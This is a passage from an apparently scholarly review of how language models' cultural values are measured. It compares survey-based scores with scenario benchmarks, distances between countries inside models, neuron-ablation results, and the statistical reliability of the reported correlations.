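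For GPT-4o-mini, the gap was small for most values, including being responsible and being helpful. Being independent, choosing one's own goals and being moderate had large gaps in many countries. The gap for a single value can also depend on the country. Choosing one's own goals had the largest gap of all 56 values for the Philippines but a small one for the United States.

When both answers are reduced to agree or disagree, they differ in 14% to 19% of cases across the seven models. The study's main measure, an F1 score, makes the gap look much bigger because it counts only how well the "disagree" answers coincide, and these are a minority of 20% to 30%. The scores range from 0.18 for GPT-3.5 to 0.56 for GPT-4o-mini. Claude Sonnet 4 averages 0.41 even though it has slightly fewer mismatches than GPT-4o-mini. The low mismatch rates, in turn, can make the answers look more consistent than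 they are, since two unrelated sets with 80% "agree" answers each would still match 68% of the time.

The direction of the mismatches differs between models. Claude Sonnet 4 endorsed a value and then chose the action against it in 903 cases, and did the reverse in only 203. Almost all of GPT-3.5's mismatches went the other way. It rejected a value and then chose the action that expressed it in 1,385 cases, and did the reverse in 36. A survey would therefore overstate how often Claude acts on these values and understate how often GPT-3.5 does.

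GPT-4o-mini, Llama 3.3 and DeepSeek-R1 tended to be less consistent when playing people from Africa and Asia than from North America and Europe. GPT-4o-mini's F1, for example, was 0.67 for the United States and 0.47 for the Philippines. But ValueActionLens compares a model only with itself, so these scores don't measure how accurately it represents people from either country, who may be inconsistent in the same way.

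Shen, Singh and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting LLM Value Probing Strategies*, ran a similar comparison with WVS questions. In one scenario about the importance of family, a spouse suggests that elderly parents move in, and the person either prepares a room or proposes an assisted-living facility nearby. The models rated each action separately, and their ratings correlated only weakly with their answers to the survey question.

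### Whether a situation expresses the intended value

Language models wrote the situations or the actions in all of these studies. If an action doesn't express the value it is supposed to, we can't learn anything about the model from a mismatch between its stated values and its choice of that action. For example, someone devoted to family could easily choose assisted living for their elderly parents because the care is better. A devout Hindu in a mainly Christian country might welcome elective holidays because she could take time off to celebrate Diwali.

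Each group of researchers checked its material, but some checks are much stronger than others. The table includes *Knowing But Not Doing* (Huang, Qin and colleagues, 2026), a study of Reddit dilemmas.

| Study | Check | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Dang and colleagues | Two people and Claude Opus 4.7 judged 300 dilemmas | A majority accepted 99% |
| Dang and colleagues | 65 Vietnamese people answered the WVS questions and matching dilemmas | Significant link for six of ten questions |
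| Shen, Clark and Mitra | 27 people from nine countries judged 90 actions | 88% reflected the value correctly |
| Huang and colleagues | Two experts looked for the action that matched a given value in 50 questions | They found it 91% of the time |
| Shen, Singh and colleagues | GPT-4 judged scenarios written by GPT-4 Turbo | Only those that passed every test remained |

The Vietnamese survey is the best of these checks because it tests whether people's values predict their choices. The correlation between people's survey answers and their choices was 0.65 for the importance of God, 0.58 for respect for authority, 0.57 for homosexuality and 0.41 for children's independence. Approval by reviewers isn't enough, since the correlation was 0.20 or less and not significant for happiness, national pride and signing petitions.

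Six out of ten overstates the agreement. One of the six is trust, where the correlation is −0.30, so people who said they trusted others apparently tended to choose the less trusting option. Another is abortion, which passed one statistical test but has a correlation of only 0.07. Dang and colleagues acknowledge that some dilemmas capture a broader value than the original question. In the happiness dilemmas, for instance, people choose between happiness and duty, which is very different from reporting how happy they are.

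In ValueActionLens, about 12% of the checked actions did not reflect the value correctly, close to the mismatch rate in the models' answers (14% to 19%). Faulty actions could therefore explain a good part of the gap. The share of correct actions was 100% for the United States and 70% for Egypt, based on only ten actions per country. Nobody from Nigeria, Pakistan or Uganda took part, so the models' apparent inconsistency in African and Asian settings may partly come from lower-quality actions.

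### Unstable values or other considerations

If the situations do express the intended values, the remaining gaps may arise because models have no stable values, so each form of a question produces a different answer. They may also arise because a situation rightly brings in considerations that the general question leaves out.

The first explanation clearly applies to some survey answers. GPT-4o's rating of God's importance dropped by three points when the scale was reversed, though the reversal gave it no reason to change its answer. But answers to situations are not as erratic as the explanation predicts. Huang and colleagues gave ten models, including GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4 and DeepSeek-V3, a standard values questionnaire and 3,000 dilemmas from Reddit. The options in each question expressed different Schwartz values. Across five wordings of the prompt, the models' scores varied by 9.3%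 on the questionnaire and 2.5% on the dilemmas. In ValueActionLens, too, the models usually gave the same answer to about seven of the eight wordings, for actions as well as statements.

If situations raise other considerations, people's questionnaire and dilemma answers should also differ. Huang and colleagues gave both tests to 47 Americans. Across ten values, questionnaire scores correlated with dilemma scores at 0.41 for people and at an average of 0.32 for the models. With only ten values compared, the difference between these correlations is small, so a mismatch of this size between a model's questionnaire and dilemma scores is not evidence that models lack values that people have.

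Yao, Hwang and colleagues (2026), in *Whose Values, Which Contexts, and What Signals?*, found an even weaker link among more than 700 people in China, Japan, South Korea and Singapore. Participants filled in a questionnaire and then ranked the values that mattered to them in specific situations. When two values had different ranks, the questionnaire predicted which came first about 53% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. The order also depended on the topic, with conformity counting for more than self-direction on questions of law and rights but for much less on personal life choices. The researchers chose situations in which reasonable people could rank values differently, so the link may be stronger in ordinary life.

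Some of the mismatches in ValueActionLens look reasonable in this light. In one, a model playing an American endorses loyalty but chooses to publicly criticise members of its religious group when it disagrees with them. In another, a model playing an Indian rejects "social power", defined as control over others, but chooses to make decisions for its team, delegate tasks and enforce deadlines. Shen, Clark and Mitra class the second case as a possible threat to human autonomy. But many managers who dislike controlling others would do the same, because a project needs someone to run it.

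Steady answers aren't proof of values either. In the Reddit dilemmas, the scores of every pair of models correlated at 0.99 or higher, whether the models were American or Chinese, and the models' average also correlated at 0.99 with the human participants' average. Perhaps everyone tends to prefer some options because they are better advice. This uniformity is a problem for comparing tests across models, because a survey score can't predict which model does better on situations if all the models make nearly the same choices.

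The gaps are unlikely to arise because models don't know how values translate into actions. Huang and colleagues told four models to pick the action that best reflected a named value, and the models were right 88.7% of the time, close to the experts' 91%. The models did slightly worse when told to act as someone who held the value. *Pseudo-Deliberation in Language Models* (2026) extends the measures of ValueActionLens to written dialogue and tracks whether the values in a model's reasoning still appear in what it then writes. This could show whether a model drops a value along the way or gives a reason for putting another one first.

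These findings apply only partly to NormAd. A dilemma sets one value against another, whereas a NormAd story usually depends on a single rule, so the situation adds less. None of these studies tests the comparison in the bottom row of the first table, where the subject is etiquette and only the form changes. Eriksson, Vartanova and Strimling have collected people's ratings of everyday behaviour in survey form. If researchers wrote stories about the same behaviours and gave models both versions, they could measure how much of a disagreement between WVS and NormAd comes from the form alone.

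## Distances between countries: surveys, model texts and internal states

Dang and colleagues needed a questionable formula to turn choices in dilemmas into positions on the cultural map. Researchers can avoid this step by comparing distances between countries, which doesn't require converting a model's texts into survey answers. If Egyptians and Indians have similar values, a model's stories for Egyptian and Indian children might also be similar, and so might its internal states for prompts that name Egypt and prompts that name India.

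### Six distances between four countries

The method has three steps.

1. Measure how far apart each pair of countries is in a survey.
2. Measure how far apart the model's texts or internal states are for the same pairs.
3. Calculate the correlation between the two sets of distances.

Four countries make six pairs, and n countries make n × (n − 1)/2 pairs. Suppose people rate the importance of God at 10 on average in Egypt, 8 in India, 5 in Germany and 4 in Sweden (invented figures). If the distance between two countries is the difference between their averages, Germany and Sweden are closest, at a distance of 1. The other pairs, from closest to farthest, are Egypt and India (2), India and Germany (3), India and Sweden (4), Egypt and Germany (5), and Egypt and Sweden (6).

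The table compares these averages with the answers of three hypothetical models, each prompted to answer for every country. The last column gives Spearman's correlation, which depends only on the order of the six distances.

| | Egypt | India | Germany | Sweden | Average error | Correlation with survey distances |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Survey | 10 | 8 | 5 | 4 | – | – |
| Model that is always too low | 7 | 5 | 2 | 1 | 3 | 1 |
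| Model that reverses the order | 1 | 3 | 6 | 7 | 4.5 | 1 |
| Model that is nearly right | 9 | 9 | 4 | 5 | 1 | 0.56 |

The first model rates every country three points too low, but the gaps between countries are exactly right. The second makes Egypt the least religious country and Sweden the most, but the gaps are still the right size. The third is never off by more than one point, yet it has the lowest correlation because it gives Egypt and India the same rating and puts Sweden above Germany.

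A correlation between distances therefore tests whether a model arranges countries as a survey does, not whether the model is aligned with any country. This holds even with dozens of questions, because shifting every country's answers by the same amount, or reversing them all, leaves the distances unchanged.

### Stories and explanations for 193 nationalities

In *Extrinsic Evaluation of Cultural Competence in Large Language Models*, Bhatt and Diaz (2024) applied the method to ordinary writing tasks. They use "extrinsic" to mean testing a model through the tasks people use it for, rather than asking it directly about its knowledge or values. They had six models, including GPT-3.5 and Llama 3 8B, write children's stories on 35 topics and short explanations of 345 others. Each prompt named one of 193 nationalities, as in "Explain elections to an Indian person in English." They collected five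 answers per prompt, about four million texts in total.

Nationality clearly affected the wording, since texts for different nationalities varied more than repeated texts for the same one. GPT-3.5's stories had heroes called Raj for Indian children and Oliver for British ones, and its explanations of politics mentioned the Lok Sabha for Indians and the Bundestag for Germans.

To compare the texts with surveys, Bhatt and Diaz ranked all the other countries twice for each country, once by how similar their texts were to that country's and once by how similar their values were. They measured text similarity with BLEU, which counts the short sequences of words that two texts share. For values, they used Hofstede's six dimensions (94 countries) and 249 WVS questions (64 countries).

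Bhatt and Diaz compared the two rankings using Kendall's correlation. In the invented survey above, India is closest to Egypt, followed by Germany and then Sweden. Suppose a model's stories for Egypt are most like those for Germany, then India, then Sweden. Both rankings put India and Germany ahead of Sweden, but they order India and Germany differently. They therefore agree on two of the three pairs of countries and disagree on one, so the correlation is (2 − 1)/3, or 0.33. Bhatt and Diaz calculated this correlation for every country and averaged the results.

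The correlations were small. They were mostly positive for Hofstede's dimensions, meaning that countries with similar values had slightly more similar texts, but mostly negative for the WVS. They showed no clear pattern across models or between stories and explanations.

Bhatt and Diaz conclude that intrinsic and extrinsic measures of cultural competence don't correlate, and that even a model that perfectly reflected every country's values might not write well for people in those countries. The second conclusion may be true, but their experiment doesn't test it, because they compared the models' texts with people's survey answers and never gave the models a survey. They therefore couldn't check whether models with better survey scores write better stories.

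BLEU is also a poor way to detect values in a story. Stories for Mexican and Spanish children could score as similar because the characters have Spanish names, even if the two countries' values differ. Two stories about obeying one's grandmother could score as different because they share few words. Bhatt and Diaz considered measures that compare meaning but found in early tests that these often failed to recognise culturally specific words. Many of the explanations also had little reason to reflect values, since they covered topics such as inertia, which works the same way in every country.

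### GPT-4o's default and its picture of four countries

Liu, Samir and colleagues measured a different distance, between a model's default judgments and those it makes when prompted to answer as someone from a given country. They collected 20 film plots each from China, India, Iran and the United States. GPT-4o and people from each country then wrote rules of thumb based on the plots, such as that it is immoral to have an affair while married.

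Other people from the same countries rated the rules from 1 to 5. GPT-4o's rules were about as accurate as the ones written by people, except for China, where people's rules scored 0.2 points higher. But people's rules were more specific to the culture. GPT-4o seems to have been accurate partly because it wrote general rules that almost anyone would accept. Naming the country in the prompt made no significant difference, perhaps because the country was already clear from the plots.

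GPT-4o itself then rated a sample of the rules, 30 times by default and 30 times as someone from each country. The researchers used the Jensen–Shannon divergence to measure how far its default ratings were from those it gave as someone from each country. The divergence was 0.12 for the United States, 0.20 for Iran, 0.24 for India and 0.33 for China. They conclude that GPT-4o is most aligned with the United States.

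However, GPT-4o produced both sets of ratings, so the distance to China is a distance to the model's picture of China, which can be wrong. A separate test used rules that people had mostly rated as stereotypical, including that it is bad to work all the time. Chinese participants moderately agreed with this rule. GPT-4o strongly agreed by default but mostly disagreed when answering as a Chinese person. If it exaggerates Chinese attitudes in this way, the distance between its default and the views of real Chinese people could be smaller than 0.33 suggests.

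The study uses no survey distances. Adding them wouldn't have helped much, because four countries give only six pairs.

### Choosing a custom and recommending it

CultureLens, the benchmark from *The Culture Within*, covers many more countries, 75 in all, with 9,261 scenarios. Researchers can use it to compare what a model chooses, what it writes and how it represents each country internally. DeepSeek-V4-Pro, a large Chinese model, extracted norms from the Cultural Atlas and turned each one into a situation, a question and two possible actions. In one scenario, a colleague in Thailand has just presented a plan with several errors. The expected answer is to point out the errors indirectly, because the documented norm is that people there generally avoid direct criticism.

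The researchers tested Llama 3.1 8B, Gemma 3 12B and Qwen 3.5 27B in two formats. In the constrained format, the model chooses between the two actions. In the unconstrained format, it gives advice in its own words, and two other models judge whether the advice matches the documented norm. Their judgments matched those of human annotators about 86% of the time and were usually stricter when they differed.

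The prompt can also include the country, a relevant value, the norm itself, or a false norm that contradicts it. The table shows the share of correct choices before the slash and the share of matching advice after it. Only 3,495 scenarios come with a value, so the two rows with a value in the prompt are not directly comparable with the others.

| Information in the prompt | Llama 3.1 8B (%) | Gemma 3 12B (%) | Qwen 3.5 27B (%) |
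|---|---|---|---|
| None | 69.9 / 43.7 | 77.8 / 40.4 | 75.9 / 51.9 |
| Country | 75.6 / 58.2 | 83.7 / 63.2 | 87.3 / 74.5 |
| Value (3,495 scenarios) | 81.6 / 64.3 | 94.1 / 60.8 | 93.4 / 75.1 |
| Country and value (3,495 scenarios) | 85.4 / 75.9 | 93.5 / 77.8 | 95.5 / 88.8 |
| Country and true norm | 93.4 / 92.6 | 98.1 / 93.1 | 98.3 / 95.5 |
| Country and false norm | 36.0 / 17.6 | 29.1 / 16.2 | 44.0 / 42.9 |

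When the prompt names only the country, the models choose the documented behaviour from a list of options in 75.6% to 87.3% of cases, but recommend it in only 58.2% to 74.5% when they write freely. The researchers conclude that multiple-choice scores overstate how well models do in free writing. This matters for NormAd and most survey-based scores, which also rely on given options.

Some of the gap comes from guessing, though. If a model can identify the custom in a share k of cases and picks between two answers at random in the rest, its accuracy is k + (1 − k)/2, so k is twice the accuracy minus 1. This gives 51.2% for Llama, 67.4% for Gemma and 74.6% for Qwen, close to the rates at which they recommend the behaviour (58.2%, 63.2% and 74.5%).

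The coin-toss assumption is a simplification, since a model that hasn't learned a custom probably follows its default. But it suggests that the two formats may measure much the same knowledge on different scales. The assumption fits Gemma least well. When Gemma chose correctly, its free advice matched the norm 69% of the time, compared with the predicted 81%.

Advice that missed the documented behaviour was not always wrong. With only the country in the prompt, the judges called between 9% and 18% of answers partially aligned. The researchers read 60 of these and found that 36 left the behaviour out, 14 presented it as optional and only 8 recommended something else. (The other two were cut off.)

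When given no cultural information, the models gave advice that matched the norms of five English-speaking countries (Australia, Canada, New Zealand, the United Kingdom and the United States) 22 to 26 percentage points more often than those of other countries. Naming the country reduced this gap to 7 to 9 points.

### What a stated value adds

If values shape norms, telling a model what people in a country value should help it predict how they behave. In the constrained format, models given only the value, and not the country, chose the right action in 82% to 94% of cases. In the Thai scenario, the value is avoiding harm or offence to others, which clearly fits indirect criticism better than direct criticism.

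The value was less useful when the models had to come up with the action themselves. On the same 3,495 scenarios, 64.3%, 60.8% and 75.1% of the advice from Llama, Gemma and Qwen matched when they were given the value, compared with 62.9%, 69.4% and 77.4% when they were given the country's name. Giving the models both worked better than giving them either one, and raised the share of matching advice by 8.4 to 13.0 points over the country's name alone.

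When asked how someone in Hungary should spend a free weekend, Gemma suggested thermal baths, a long walk and a film, although the documented norm is that free time revolves around family. When the prompt also included the value, Gemma put visiting family first. In this example, the country's name led Gemma to a range of plausible suggestions, and the value helped it pick the relevant one.

Part of the improvement could come from the wording, because DeepSeek wrote each value to fit a particular norm. Adding the value still raised the share of matching advice by 6.6 to 11.1 points in the 2,208 scenarios where the value and the norm had no content words in common, compared with 12.7 to 21.7 points where they shared at least two. The gain also varied by value. It was only 2 to 6 points for interpersonal conformity, which is close to the politeness that models recommend anyway, and 11 to 19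 points for tradition.

These results support a connection between values and norms, but the connection to survey scores is weaker. A model could learn from a WVS average that Hungarians consider family important, but not that family is the relevant value in a question about weekends. The values in CultureLens do provide that information.

### True and false norms

When the prompt included the country and the true norm, all three models gave matching advice more than 92% of the time. When it gave a false norm instead, such as that Thais generally give direct criticism, the models usually followed it. Their advice then matched the documented norm in only 16% to 43% of cases, less often than when the prompt contained no cultural information. The true-norm condition is similar to NormAd's rule-of-thumb condition, and these results confirm that a high score there isn't evidence of cultural knowledge.

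In many of these cases the models had learned the custom. The researchers looked at scenarios that Llama and Gemma got right when given only the country. With a false norm added, Llama still gave the right advice in 25.5% of these scenarios and Gemma in 17.6%. When the researchers blocked the models from using the words of the false norm while answering, these figures rose to 88.9% and 85.7%.

The models were also influenced by where a norm supposedly came from. If the prompt attributed the false norm to a guide to local customs, the share of correct advice fell to between 5.0% and 7.5%. If the user expressed doubt about it, the share rose to between 43% and 91%.

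Training on correct advice for each country improved the models' answers when the prompt gave only the country, but made them even more likely to accept false norms. Adding examples of false norms to the training fixed this. The models then gave the right advice in 85% to 92% of cases with false norms, but followed true norms slightly less often.

### A map of countries inside the model

A model processes a prompt in successive layers, each of which represents the prompt as a long list of numbers. *The Culture Within* measures how a model represents a country by using these numbers from just before the model starts to answer. For each model, the researchers used one layer near the middle, chosen in advance.

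They first measured how much naming a country in the prompt changed each model's internal state. Of all 75 countries, the United States caused the smallest change in every model, so a prompt without a country leaves the model in nearly the same state as one that names the United States. Naming a country tended to improve the advice more when it changed the internal state more, with correlations of .56 for Llama, .49 for Gemma and .65 for Qwen. These results are internal evidence of the American default that appears in many survey results.

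To measure the distance between two countries, the researchers averaged the numbers over each country's scenarios and subtracted the average for all 75 countries. They then calculated the cosine distance between the two results, which is 0 if the countries differ from the average in the same direction and 2 if they differ in opposite directions.

They did the same with Wave 7 of the WVS, using each country's average answers to 33 questions on subjects such as religion, trust and gender roles, plus its two coordinates on the Inglehart–Welzel map. The survey covers 43 of the 75 countries, which makes 903 pairs. The next table shows the correlations between the two sets of distances.

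| | Llama 3.1 8B | Gemma 3 12B | Qwen 3.5 27B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Layer fixed in advance | .34 | .28 | .52 |
| The same, with geography removed | .25 | .23 | .44 |
| Layer with the highest correlation | .51 | .53 | .54 |
| The same, with geography removed | .43 | .47 | .46 |

All the correlations are positive, so countries with similar survey answers tend to be close together in the models' internal states. But the match is loose, especially for Llama and Gemma. Qwen has the highest correlation at the layers fixed in advance, while all three models have nearly equal correlations at their best layers. Qwen's lead may therefore reflect the choice of layer more than a better representation of the world's values.

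### Removing geography

Neighbouring countries often have similar values and often appear together in texts. A model could therefore seem to have learned about values when it has only learned which countries are near each other. The researchers controlled for this in four steps.

1. Rank the 903 pairs by survey distance and again by distance inside the model.
2. Describe each pair geographically by the distance between the two countries on the globe, whether they are in different world regions, and whether they are in different subregions.
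3. Use these three facts to predict each pair's rank in the survey and in the model, and subtract the predictions from the actual ranks.
4. Correlate what is left.

Suppose geography predicts a rank of 300 for Germany and Turkey in both lists, but they rank 500th in the survey and 450th in the model. They are then 200 places further apart than predicted in the survey and 150 places further apart in the model. Because both differences go in the same direction, this pair raises the correlation. If the model had ranked them 300th, the pair would add nothing to it.

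Controlling for geography lowered the correlations by .05 to .09 at the layers chosen in advance. Each country appears in 42 of the 903 pairs, so the pairs are not independent, and the researchers therefore tested the correlations by randomly reassigning the country names in the model's distances 2,000 times. At most one shuffle matched the real correlation, so chance is an unlikely explanation.

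But the control doesn't remove the effect of the scenarios themselves. Each country's average is based on scenarios from its own Cultural Atlas profile. If Egypt and Iraq have similar customs, their scenarios will be similar too, and their averages could be close even if the countries' names had no effect on the model. If countries with similar values also tend to have similar profiles, the correlation with the WVS would partly reflect the Atlas. Running the same scenarios with every country's name would separate what the model associates with a country from the effect of the scenario text.

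The same problem affects comparisons between models. The distances between countries in the models' internal states correlate at .70 to .86 from one model to another, far more than they correlate with the survey. The researchers think this is because the models learned from similar descriptions of countries, but all three were also given the same scenarios, which may also raise the correlations.

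None of these correlations shows whether a model gives better advice about the countries it places accurately. The researchers found that models were better at resisting false norms about countries they represented as very different from the rest, with correlations of .43, .46 and .68. For this they used only the change caused by naming a country, which largely avoids the problem with the scenarios. However, a model can represent a country as different from the others without placing it where a survey does.

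### Shared neurons

Another way to look for a common basis is to disable part of a model and see which test scores fall. Yamamoto and colleagues did this with the neurons that help models answer BLEnD's questions on food, sport and work. The table shows six models' scores on four cultural tests before and after they disabled these neurons. "n.s." means the drop was not significantly larger than when they disabled the same number of random neurons.

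| Model | BLEnD, other topics | CulturalBench | NormAd, country alone | WorldValuesBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 12B | 64.2 → 37.9 | 78.1 → 62.0 | 58.5 → 52.0 | 64.1 → 58.5 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 61.4 → 40.0 | 81.3 → 69.8 (n.s.) | 58.8 → 52.3 | 64.5 → 61.0 (n.s.) |
| Qwen 3 14B | 66.0 → 35.8 | 76.9 → 57.1 | 56.9 → 49.0 | 65.2 → 60.7 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 60.2 → 32.2 | 70.5 → 36.9 | 47.7 → 37.7 | 64.1 → 51.7 |
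| Phi-4 | 63.9 → 35.1 | 78.3 → 57.7 | 59.7 → 51.8 (n.s.) | 65.0 → 66.5 (n.s.) |
| Falcon 3 10B | 58.0 → 35.5 | 71.7 → 56.8 | 55.3 → 48.8 | 58.0 → 59.2 (n.s.) |
| Guessing | 25 | 25 | 33 | 50 |

The neurons matter most for everyday knowledge. BLEnD scores fell significantly in all six models, and CulturalBench and NormAd scores fell significantly in five. WorldValuesBench scores fell significantly in only three models and improved slightly in two others.

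Llama, one of those three, is doubtful evidence because the damage extended beyond culture. Its score fell from 77 to 52 on a general test of common sense, and from 64 to 49, about the level of guessing, on a test of whether a sentence answers a question.

The effect on survey predictions in Gemma 3 12B and Qwen 3 is larger than it looks, because guessing alone scores about 50 points on WorldValuesBench. Gemma scored only 14 points above guessing and lost 5.6 of them, or 39%. It lost 67% of its lead over guessing on BLEnD, 30% on CulturalBench and 26% on NormAd. At least in these two models, some of the neurons that help with questions about food also help predict survey answers.

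Yamamoto and colleagues repeated the search in Gemma 3 12B using NormAd stories in place of BLEnD questions. Switching off the neurons they found lowered scores on all four cultural tests. Scores on NormAd and WorldValuesBench still fell when they switched off only the neurons found with BLEnD but not with NormAd. Etiquette, everyday knowledge and survey answers therefore seem to depend on partly overlapping parts of this model.

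The researchers conclude that these neurons store many separate pieces of cultural knowledge. The most important one in Gemma 3 12B contributed to the right answer on only 29% of the BLEnD questions they examined, spread across topics and countries, so the neurons don't seem to act as a general switch for cultural questions.

A separate search for neurons tied to individual countries suggests this sharing has limits. Switching off the neurons for Mexico hurt BLEnD scores most for Mexico and, on average over the six models, next most for Spain. Switching off those for South Korea also tended to affect scores for North Korea. NormAd scores showed no such clear pattern. The neurons that help a model recall what Mexicans eat may therefore contribute little to its knowledge of Mexican manners in particular.

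Two tests can rely on some of the same neurons without their scores rising and falling together. Poor eyesight would make someone worse at both reading and archery, but good readers are not necessarily good archers. Switching neurons off shows which ones a model needs for both tests, but the correlation between scores also depends on everything else that makes one model better than another.

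## How much the published correlations can tell us

In the studies that include both kinds of test, the correlations range from strongly negative to strongly positive. Most of the correlations in the table are calculated from the papers' published scores rather than reported in the papers. Those for Yamamoto and colleagues' six models use the scores from before the researchers disabled any neurons.

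| Study | Survey side | Other side | Units | Correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agarwal and colleagues | Similarity to Indian opinion | CulturalBench / NormAd, country alone | 11 models | −0.47 / −0.73 |
| Agarwal and colleagues, without the five models that couldn't apply a stated rule | Similarity to Indian opinion | CulturalBench / NormAd, country alone | 6 models | 0.77 / −0.55 |
| Yamamoto and colleagues | Predicted WVS answers (WorldValuesBench) | BLEnD / CulturalBench / NormAd, country alone | 6 models | 0.78 / 0.56 / 0.17 |
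| Shi and colleagues | GlobalOpinionQA | CultureBank scenarios | 4 models | −0.59 |
| *CAReDiO* | Fit with WVS answers | Harder form of CulturalBench | 7 training sets, for Qwen / Gemma | 0.29 / 0.94 |
| Kabir and colleagues | Map questions with fixed options | The same questions, answered freely | 5 models | 0.43 |
| Huang and colleagues | Values questionnaire | Choices in dilemmas | 10 values | 0.32 |
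| Bhatt and Diaz | Distances between countries | Similarity of stories and explanations | 64 or 94 countries | Near 0 |
| *The Culture Within* | Distances between countries | Distances inside the model | 903 pairs of 43 countries | 0.28 to 0.52 |

Only Agarwal and colleagues and Yamamoto and colleagues provide data for comparing survey scores with NormAd scores across models, and neither dataset covers more than eleven models. The two datasets support different conclusions, perhaps because of how the survey answers were scored. WorldValuesBench marks each predicted answer right or wrong, so a weak model can't raise its score by spreading its answers, as some weak models probably did in the Indian data.

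None of these studies shows whether the countries whose survey answers a model reproduces well are also the ones whose etiquette it judges well. The correlations in the table can also mislead, because the scores are noisy, the samples are small, and the models differ in general ability.

### Noise in the scores

Reliability is the share of the variation in a set of scores that reflects real differences and not chance. It runs from 0 to 1. Noise in either test pulls the correlation between them towards zero, by an amount that the psychologist Charles Spearman worked out in 1904:

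observed correlation = true correlation × √(reliability of test A × reliability of test B)

Suppose a model's survey fit and its judgment of etiquette have a true correlation of 0.8 across countries. If the survey scores have a reliability of 0.8 and the NormAd scores 0.4, a researcher will observe a correlation of only about 0.45, which is the true correlation multiplied by the square root of the product of the two reliabilities (0.57). Even if the true correlation were 1, the observed correlation would be 0.57.

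A reliability of 0.4 is realistic for NormAd's country scores. Their margin of error of about 17 percentage points corresponds to a standard error of 8.8 points. If a model's true accuracy varies between countries with a standard deviation of 7 points, the real variance is 49 and the noise variance is 78, so the reliability is 49/(49 + 78), or 0.39.

The same benchmark is much more dependable for comparing models than for comparing countries, because a model's score averaged over all 1,818 yes-or-no stories has a standard error of only about one point. Noise could therefore explain a weak correlation across countries more easily than an equally weak one across models.

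In principle, researchers can correct for unreliability by dividing the observed correlation by the square root (0.45/0.57 gives back 0.8), but they need to know the reliabilities, and few studies report them. *GYROval* (Didenko, Shabanova and colleagues, 2026) reviewed fourteen tests of models' values or cultural orientation and found statistics on the stability of the measurements for only three. The correction also assumes that the errors in the two tests are unrelated. If a model favours the first option in both, this shared bias can raise the correlation instead of lowering it.

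### A dozen models

Suppose a researcher tests twelve models and finds a correlation of 0.45. The standard way to calculate a 95% confidence interval has four steps.

1. Convert the correlation r with the formula z = ½ × ln((1 + r)/(1 − r)). Here z is 0.485.
2. Calculate the standard error, 1/√(n − 3), where n is the number of models. For twelve models it is 1/3.
3. Go 1.96 standard errors in each direction, which gives −0.169 and 1.138.
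4. Convert both numbers back into correlations, which gives −0.17 and 0.81.

The true correlation could thus be slightly negative or strongly positive. The next table applies the same steps to five of the correlations above.

| Scores compared | Models | Correlation | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Indian opinion and NormAd | 11 | −0.73 | −0.92 to −0.23 |
| Indian opinion and CulturalBench | 11 | −0.47 | −0.83 to 0.18 |
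| Indian opinion and CulturalBench, without the five weak models | 6 | 0.77 | −0.11 to 0.97 |
| WorldValuesBench and BLEnD | 6 | 0.78 | −0.09 to 0.97 |
| GlobalOpinionQA and CultureBank scenarios | 4 | −0.59 | −0.99 to 0.86 |

Only the first interval excludes zero. For an observed correlation of 0.45, the interval would exclude zero only with at least 20 models. In *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026) ran 53 models on 56 benchmarks of capability and safety. Even with that many models, the interval around 0.45 would run from 0.20 to 0.64.

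These calculations treat every model as an independent case, which makes the intervals too narrow. Four of the Indian models are retrained versions of three global models in the same comparison. Didenko and colleagues found that two of their twenty models, Alice AI LLM and YandexGPT, made the same choice in all 214 scenarios that both answered, so the study effectively had nineteen. Desai and colleagues account for such similarities by resampling whole families of models when they estimate uncertainty.

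### General ability

If larger models do better on both tests because they read and reason better, the scores will correlate even if cultural fit doesn't contribute to the correlation. If this general ability improves only one of the scores, it can hide a real connection between them.

A benchmark's scores may not measure what its name suggests. In one example from BBQ, a test of social bias, models read that John and Maria often go to the gym together and are asked who is strong. The correct answer is that there isn't enough information to tell. Desai and colleagues found that BBQ's accuracy scores rank models more like reasoning tests do than like other bias tests do.

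Survey scores don't reliably improve with language ability. *Multilingual != Multicultural* (Rystrøm, Kirk and Hale, 2025) compared models of different sizes or generations within three families: Google's Gemma, AI2's OLMo, and OpenAI's models from GPT-3.5 Turbo to GPT-4o. Each model had to imagine surveying people on topics from the WVS, in English, Danish, Dutch or Portuguese. The prompts named no country, so the language was the only hint of which country was meant. The alignment score was the correlation, across all topics, between the share of imagined respondents in favour and the share of real respondents in favour.

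Gemma models with better language skills were also closer to the survey answers in all four languages. The other two families showed no consistent pattern. In an earlier version of the paper, which did not include OLMo, the coefficient for OpenAI's models was 0.11 in English, 0.01 in Danish and −0.19 in Dutch. Each coefficient is based on only three models, which also differ in how OpenAI trained them.

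In the same version, Rystrøm and colleagues found that a model's self-consistency, meaning how similar its answers are when it is asked about the same topics again, predicted alignment better than language ability did. Part of this effect is arithmetic, because their alignment score is itself a correlation, and noisy answers lower it whatever the model's values are. Repeated samples of real respondents correlated at 0.66 to 0.84, and the models were less consistent.

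On situated tests, the effect of model size depends on the task. In the Portuguese study by Branco and colleagues, the larger Llama model beat the smaller one by 23 points on the new questions but by only 7 on the BLEnD-style ones, when both were told the context. In tests by Yamamoto and colleagues, Gemma 3 27B beat Gemma 3 12B by three points on CulturalBench, matched it on NormAd and scored three points lower on BLEnD.

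Ability matters most when the NormAd prompt includes the rule of thumb. In that condition, the two frontier models Singh and colleagues tested beat all five small ones. When the prompt gave only the country, GPT-5.6 Luna did no better than the best small model. *MSQA* (2026), which tested 21 models on 1,064 questions from 11 language groups, likewise found that strong multilingual performance can hide weak cultural knowledge.

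### Removing the effect of ability

A partial correlation estimates how two scores relate among models of equal ability. If A is the survey score, B the situated score and G a measure of general ability, the formula is:

partial correlation = (r_AB − r_AG × r_BG) / √((1 − r_AG²) × (1 − r_BG²))

In the Indian data, NormAd's rule-of-thumb score can stand in for general ability, because applying a stated rule takes hardly any cultural knowledge. Similarity to Indian opinion correlates at −0.47 with CulturalBench and −0.84 with the rule-of-thumb score, and the two benchmark scores correlate at 0.78 with each other. Controlling for the rule-of-thumb score changes the correlation between similarity to Indian opinion and CulturalBench from −0.47 to about 0.55 (0.185/0.34). Among models equally good at applying rules, then, those closer to Indian opinion tended to know more about India.

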